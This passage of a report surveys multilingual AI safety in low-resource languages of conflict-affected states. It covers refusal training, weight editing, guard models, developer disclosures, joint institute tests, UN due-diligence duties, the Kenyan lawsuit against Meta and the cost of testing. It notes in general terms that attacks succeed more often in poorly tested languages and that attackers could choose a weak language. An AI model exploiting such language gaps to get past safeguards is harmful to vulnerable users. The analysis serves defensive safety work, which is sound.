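DPO made responses in Arabic much safer but did almost nothing for Swahili, where MPO cut the rate of unsafe responses by more than two-thirds. Zhao and colleagues used only 100 questions, translated by Google into six languages, and a machine with eight A100 GPUs. MPO also did best when they switched to weaker translation software, which is useful for languages that machines translate badly. In Gemma-2-9B, which was already safer, the average rate fell only from 11.0% to 6.8%.

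MPO depends on the model already being safe in English. When the team used the Swahili gap as the target for every language, the average failure rate rose to 44.5%, higher than with no training. Scores for conversation, general knowledge and mathematics changed little with MPO, but none of those tests measures whether a model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous. Because the training pairs all concern safety, such refusals could rise without the team noticing.

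Consistency losses do not need replies in the target language. Lemofouet and colleagues describe one called MLC, which trains a model so that its internal representations of the same request point in similar directions in every language. *Multilingual Collaborative Defense for Large Language Models* (2025) applies a similar idea without changing the model's weights. It trains only a "soft prompt", a block of numbers placed before each request in place of written safety instructions. Its loss includes both harmful and harmless requests, which should help limit over-refusal.

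### Editing the weights directly

Some researchers try to change only the few parts of a model that matter for safety in a given language. Soteria, which Banerjee and colleagues summarise and partly developed, identifies the attention heads that contribute most to harmful output in each language and adjusts them, changing about 3% of the model's parameters. Attention heads are the components that control which earlier words the model draws on as it writes. Safety improved in all ten languages tested, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and general ability held up.

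Sparse weight editing searches for the small set of weights that carry safety in a well-resourced language. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, it then calculates a transformation that moves harmful requests in other languages into the region those weights respond to. This takes one calculation instead of the many small steps of ordinary training. In eight languages, the method reduced successful attacks with little loss of reasoning ability. A related method copies whole layers from a safe model into one that performs better in the target language. This could suit African-language models that never had safety training, provided their structure matches the safe model's.

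*One Anchor for All* (2026) combines editing with training by using English safety examples to update only the neurons that affect safety in several languages. On a version of Gemma that reads images and text, attacks succeeded about 6% of the time, compared with nearly 11% after MLC training.

Like conditional steering, these edits can strengthen the link between recognising harm and refusing, but they are unlikely to help much if the model barely understands the language. Lemofouet and colleagues expect only marginal gains for African languages until models learn from more text in those languages.

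### The five remedies compared

| Remedy | Over-refusal | Computing needs | Native speakers | Tested in Burmese, Amharic or Tigrinya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate, then classify | Depends on the cut-off | One translation per message, no training | Not required, but needed to catch lost slurs | Amharic |
| Small guard model | Part of the F1 score, unknown on real messages | Training and running one small model | Required for labels and corrections | Amharic (larger guards in Burmese) |
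| Training on refusals | From a large fall to a large rise, depending on model and test | One GPU for the smaller project | Used for Amharic by Azime and colleagues, optional with generated data | Amharic |
| New objective (MPO) | Not covered by the tests of general ability | Eight GPUs, 100 questions per language | Not required | None |
| Editing attention heads (Soteria) | Not covered by the tests of general ability | About 3% of parameters changed | Not required | None |

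The methods that need no native speakers have the least evidence in these languages, and somebody who reads the language still has to check whether they worked. None of the five methods seems to have a published result in Tigrinya. For Amharic, a team with a model's weights could start with plain refusal training and add a small guard model. Teams that use a commercial model through its maker's service can't train or edit it, so they have to rely on a guard model, translation and people.

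### Reviewers, reports and local partners

Azime and colleagues hired three annotators and a coordinator for each of their ten languages. They recruited people with backgrounds in fields such as linguistics and translation, trained them, gave them trial tasks, and paid them more than the average daily wage in their countries. Because the material could be distressing, annotators could take breaks and ask for support.

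Local reviewers caught errors that software had missed. They rated at least 98.9% of the machine-written scenarios as plausible in each of nine language groups, but only 84.8% in Wolof, which is spoken in Senegal.

Volunteers are harder to find. Neuwinger and colleagues prepared review forms in 60 languages for unpaid safety experts and received 15 responses, covering 11 languages. Payment probably isn't the only reason for the difference, since few people have both the safety experience and the language skills the study required. But a developer who wants an Amharic reviewer next month and again after the next update will need to hire one.

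Reviewers' time also limits how many messages a guard can send to them. In the earlier example of a Burmese advice line, Llama Guard 3 would flag about 1,130 of the 10,000 requests. At half a minute each, reading them would take more than nine hours, nearly all of it spent on harmless messages. A more accurate guard would save money and spare users unnecessary refusals.

An escalation channel gets an urgent case to someone who can read it and has the authority to act. No study seems to have tested how well such channels work for chat models, but Facebook's record suggests what they need. When UN investigators reported a dangerous post, Facebook removed it only after they reached a contact inside the company. An advice line could let users report a reply in their own language and send the report to a native reader, who would have to answer by a deadline. If a model recommended a rat poison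 as food, the reader could block that advice the same day and add the poison's market name to the guard's training examples.

Local partners, such as clinics, radio stations and refugee groups, can warn an operator about a new slur or a closed road before either appears in any dataset. They take risks by helping, as local volunteers in Myanmar did when users blamed them for Facebook's ban on "kalar". An operator can reduce that risk by keeping partners' names private and saying publicly that it makes the decisions itself.

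## Who tests these languages, and who is responsible for the results?

An aid organisation planning an advice line in Somali needs to know how safely each model answers in Somali. Developers rarely publish that information. Governments and outside researchers have tested models in other languages, but they have also mostly left out the smaller languages of countries at war.

### What developers disclose

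When a company releases a major model, it usually publishes a report on how it tested the model, called a system card or model card. The table shows the language information in three documents from 2025 and 2026.

| Document | Type of test | Languages | Results for each language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Harmful and harmless requests | Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Russian | No |
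| | General knowledge | 42, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa | No |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Automated safety test | "Multiple languages" | No |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-safeguard | General knowledge | 14 | Yes |

The most detailed safety results are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model. Anthropic tested requests in 16 policy areas and measured how often the model's replies gave no help with the requested harm. The rate was 94.67% without a system prompt (the instructions an operator places before a conversation) and 99.53% with the prompt that Anthropic uses in its own app. The model almost never refused harmless requests in either setting.

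People in countries on the World Bank's 2026 list widely use four of the seven languages: Arabic, English, French and Russian. But none of the seven is low-resource, and averaging their results can hide a weak one. If each language had the same number of requests and six had perfect scores, the seventh could score as low as 62.7% without the system prompt and 96.7% with it. Other combinations of scores could produce the same averages, but a reader can't rule this one out.

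Without safety instructions, the model gave harmful replies about 11 times as often as it did in Anthropic's app, which matters to anyone building an advice line. Anthropic encourages developers to add such instructions, but its results don't show how well they work in Amharic or Somali.

Anthropic already tests general knowledge in many more languages than it uses to test responses to harmful requests. The knowledge test, Global MMLU, covers 42 languages, including Amharic, Hausa and Somali, and the model answered 94.0% of questions correctly on average across them. A high score on this test doesn't guarantee that the model will answer safely in those languages.

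Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives one figure for multilingual safety, a change of less than 0.2 percentage points from the previous model, and doesn't name the languages alongside it. The evaluation was automated, so any weakness of the grader in a particular language could affect the figure. Google has released newer models since.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a classifier that applies a written safety policy. *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives separate scores for 14 languages, but these come from a professionally translated knowledge test and don't measure how well the model detects harm. OpenAI says it uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose what a similar system of its own should assess. If a small classifier misses a threat in Burmese, the better system may never assess it.

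OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reports that this newer chat model gives safer replies than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and red-teaming. This result does not compare safety across languages. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions, in a note on its alignment tests, that observing no failures does not establish reliability in every setting, and the same caution applies to languages that nobody has tested.

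Meta has promised to explain in its safety reports where its evaluations fell short. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* focuses on catastrophic risks, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. Tests for these risks would not show whether Meta's assistant gives a displaced family bad advice in Tigrinya.

The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, writes in its July 2026 brief, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, that developers rarely do safety training outside English, and then only in a few well-resourced languages. Most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The brief mainly addresses the risk that models will help with weapons and cyberattacks. Developers have strong reasons to close gaps in that area, so coverage of local dangers is unlikely to be better.

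### Joint tests by government institutes

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test models and develop testing methods. In a joint exercise published in 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested models in Cantonese, English, Persian, French, Japanese, Korean, Swahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes translated a common set of questions about privacy, crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks. People then assessed the replies and compared their assessments with an automated grader's.

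In the exercise, the institutes found that the strength of safeguards and the reliability of automated grading varied between languages. But they had no standard marking rules and no way to control for differences in how people translated questions or judged answers. A lower score in Swahili than in French could therefore mean that the model was less safe in Swahili, or that the Swahili graders were stricter. The institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a verdict on whether a system was safe.

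Some of the languages tested are spoken in conflict-affected states. Many people in eastern Congo speak Swahili, and the Persian results offer some guidance for Dari in Afghanistan. The exercise did not cover Burmese, Amharic, Tigrinya, Oromo, Somali, Hausa or Pashto. Several of the languages tested are spoken in countries with safety institutes, such as Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya. A country in the middle of a war is much less likely to have an institute that can provide translators and graders.

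### Outside testers

Independent researchers could fill some of the gaps, but they also concentrate on English. Yong and Kreutzer (2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers on language-model safety published between 2020 and 2024 and found about ten times as much research on English as on Mandarin, the next most studied language. Papers about English often did not specify which language they covered, so readers could mistake an English result for a general one.

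Commercial testers cover more languages. Welo Data has tested nine models for unsafe replies in 51 languages, 35 of them low-resource. This shows that broad testing is practical, but Welo Data sells multilingual data and evaluations, so it benefits when tests reveal a need for them.

Developers of open models can leave much of the safety testing to others. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* describes how members of its research community tested Aya 101, a multilingual model whose model card explicitly left red-teaming to the community. They first had to build a dataset and a testing system. Their harm categories included violent conflict, and they drew on recent news to make the requests harder to anticipate. Native and near-native speakers checked the results, but the finished prompts mixed English only with Hindi or Romanian. Volunteers choose languages they know, so leaving tests to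 them does not ensure that anyone will cover Somali.

The small humanitarian experiment by Mozilla.ai is a better example of what outside testers can do. Mozilla.ai published the scenarios, the guard models' rules in English and Persian, the code and the full results. A developer could rerun the test after changing a model, and a Persian speaker could challenge a judgement without repeating the whole study.

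### The UN Guiding Principles

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. Under these principles, governments have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and victims should have access to a remedy. The principles are not a treaty, so a victim can't sue a company simply for breaking them, but governments can write similar duties into law.

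A company's responsibility to respect rights covers harm it causes or contributes to, as well as harm linked to its products through a business partner. If an aid organisation's advice line gives dangerous answers because the underlying model is unsafe in Hausa, the developer shares responsibility for the problem. The organisation also has to check whether the model suits the people it serves.

Under the principles, companies should carry out due diligence, which means finding possible harms, acting on them, tracking whether the action works and explaining publicly what they have done. If a company can't address everything at once, it should start with the most severe harms. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and how hard it would be to put right. A risk of death is therefore important even when there are few users.

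UN guidance asks for heightened due diligence in conflict areas. A company must study the conflict itself, including who is fighting, what could trigger more violence and how its own activities might affect the different sides. For a developer whose model people use in Ethiopia, this could involve the following steps:

1. Ask Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya speakers from different communities which answers could get someone hurt, and test those cases along with ordinary harmful requests.
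2. Repair serious failures before release or limit the features that cause them, for example by adding a guard model or sending urgent cases to a person.
3. Repeat the test after each major update, and whenever fighting or a new form of incitement changes the risks.
4. Publish the languages, methods and results, and give users a way to report a dangerous answer in their own language.

The World Bank's conflict list could help developers decide where to begin, and anyone can reproduce it because it uses only public data. But the list published in July 2026 covers deaths only up to May, so a war that began in June would not affect it until the next year. Developers would also need to follow current events and listen to people in the region.

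David Kaye, then the UN expert on freedom of expression, gave similar advice about Ethiopia to Facebook and other social media companies. He urged them to keep in regular contact with the authorities and civil society and to create channels for urgent reports. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) notes that he did so nearly a year before the war began. The conflict needs separate study because once a government is fighting in a civil war, regular contact with it could put its opponents at risk. A company would then need other contacts too.

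### Staying out of a country

A developer that tries to avoid these duties by not offering its model in countries at war can still have users who speak those countries' languages. For example, a company that leaves out Somalia can have Somali-speaking users in Kenya. Companies publish lists of supported countries, and may leave one out because of sanctions, local laws or security concerns. These lists don't show which languages a company has tested, since it can offer its model throughout Nigeria without testing it in Hausa.

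Withdrawing a model can prevent some harm, particularly if an armed group would otherwise get a very capable one. But people who lose access may turn to a downloadable model, a reseller or an assistant built into another app. A downloadable model may be much less safe in their language, like the small models that rarely refused harmful Amharic requests. A reseller may use a good model but remove its safety instructions or keep records of private conversations. In either case, the original developer is less likely to hear about a dangerous answer.

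Heightened due diligence includes planning how to withdraw a model. Before closing access, a developer would need to find out which clinics or aid organisations rely on the model, warn them and give them time to replace it. If the risk is too urgent for that, the developer could limit dangerous features first and keep basic health and safety information available.

### The case against Meta in Kenya

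A lawsuit in Kenya is testing whether a technology company can be held legally liable for its part in a conflict in another country. Abrham Meareg, whose father Meareg Amare was murdered in Ethiopia, filed the case on 14 December 2022 with Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty International legal adviser, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation. They allege that Facebook's algorithms amplified hateful content during the Tigray war.

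*Facebook Posts 'Led To My Dad's Murder'* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that posts falsely described Meareg Amare as a supporter and funder of militant Tigrayans and gave his home address. Some commenters complained that the posts would only warn him, and urged people to act quickly. Other posts falsely accused Tekle of being an agent of Tigray's ruling party. He says he fears for his safety and can't return to Ethiopia.

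Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it was not registered in the country, and that the dispute was a matter of contract that Facebook's terms of service assigned to courts in the United States. In April 2025 the High Court rejected these arguments, finding that it could hear the case because Facebook had been operating a content review centre in Nairobi when the petition was filed. It also considered the questions about rights important enough for a bench of several judges.

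That ruling allows the case to proceed but does not hold Meta liable for the killing. The petitioners later applied to add new evidence, which Meta opposed, and the court scheduled a hearing on that application for 12 November 2026, almost four years after the case began. Even if such a case ends in compensation for a family, it takes too long to protect the next person whose address appears online.

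Sama, the contractor that ran the review centre, stopped the work in March 2023, according to Meta. The reasoning about the centre could give companies a legal incentive to review posts elsewhere or replace reviewers with software, because having reviewers in a country would help its courts claim authority. Courts could reduce that incentive by also considering where a company offers its product and where people suffer harm.

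The case against Meta only partly shows how a claim against a chat model developer might proceed. The claimants can point to public Facebook posts, while a chatbot conversation may exist only in the developer's records. The developer could also argue that the attacker caused the harm, much as Meta might blame the people who wrote the posts. Evidence that the developer knew its safeguards failed in Tigrinya, or never tested them, would help a claimant show that the developer was careless, but the claimant would still have to connect that failure to the injury.

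### Who should pay for testing?

A basic test costs less than people might expect given the number of languages. The estimate below is for a set of 1,000 requests translated into Amharic, with replies averaging 1,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Human work is priced at $19 to $54 an hour, the rate that one project reviewed by Mustafa and Wu paid to adapt prompts. The estimate allows five minutes to correct each translation and five minutes for each of two people to grade each reply.

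| Cost | First test | Test after an update |
|---|---|---|
| Generating replies | about $42 | about $42 |
| Correcting translations | $1,600–4,500 | none |
| Grading replies | $3,200–9,000 | $3,200–9,000 |
| Total | $4,800–13,500 | $3,200–9,000 |

At these rates, a first test in 11 languages would cost about $53,000 to $149,000. This excludes recruitment, training, support for people who read distressing material, and writing local requests. Those could easily cost more than the grading. Even so, a leading developer could probably afford basic tests in the main languages of conflict-affected states.

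Repairs could be a stronger reason to worry about cost. *Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, 2024) points out that most ways of improving safety work on particular languages and that reliable test data exists for only a few. A developer might therefore have to repeat much of the work for each language. More recently, though, Neuwinger and colleagues found that safety training carried over to languages missing from their data. A company could train broadly first, then pay for separate repairs only where tests still found failures.

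Developers can also argue that they should spend limited safety budgets where they have the most users, and that newer models are closing the gap between languages. GPT-5.6 Luna scored almost as well for safety in ten African languages as in English. If that pattern holds everywhere, an expensive programme for a small language might prevent few harms beyond those that general improvements would prevent.

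Whether this argument holds depends on tests that developers have not published. Claude Haiku 4.5 still had a wide gap between English and African languages, so improvement in one company's models doesn't establish that another's are safe. Having few users is also weak evidence of little danger in a conflict, because a user may threaten people who have never used the model. Low use may also result from poor quality, in which case setting priorities by use would permanently leave a language among the last to be improved.

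Users can't make up for missing tests by choosing a model carefully. A Tigrinya speaker can see that a model writes good Tigrinya but can't see whether the developer tested if it refuses harmful requests in Tigrinya. An aid organisation could pay for its own test, but if ten organisations use the same model, each may pay to find the same fault. It makes more sense for the developer to test the model and for each organisation to test what it adds, such as local instructions and a safety filter.

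Developers could share the cost of translating test requests and having native speakers write new ones. An independent institute could keep some of the requests private so that companies can't train their models on them. Small teams that release open models would still need help paying for tests, since they may earn nothing from their models. Donors or governments could fund those teams' tests without accepting responsibility for a wealthy company's products.

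Publishing results for each language would add little to the cost, but it might help attackers choose which language to use. A developer could reduce that risk by fixing severe weaknesses before disclosing the details. Keeping the names of tested languages secret offers much less protection, because an attacker can try a few requests in each language for almost nothing. Someone who needs to know whether an answer about a landmine is reliable can't safely test it that way.
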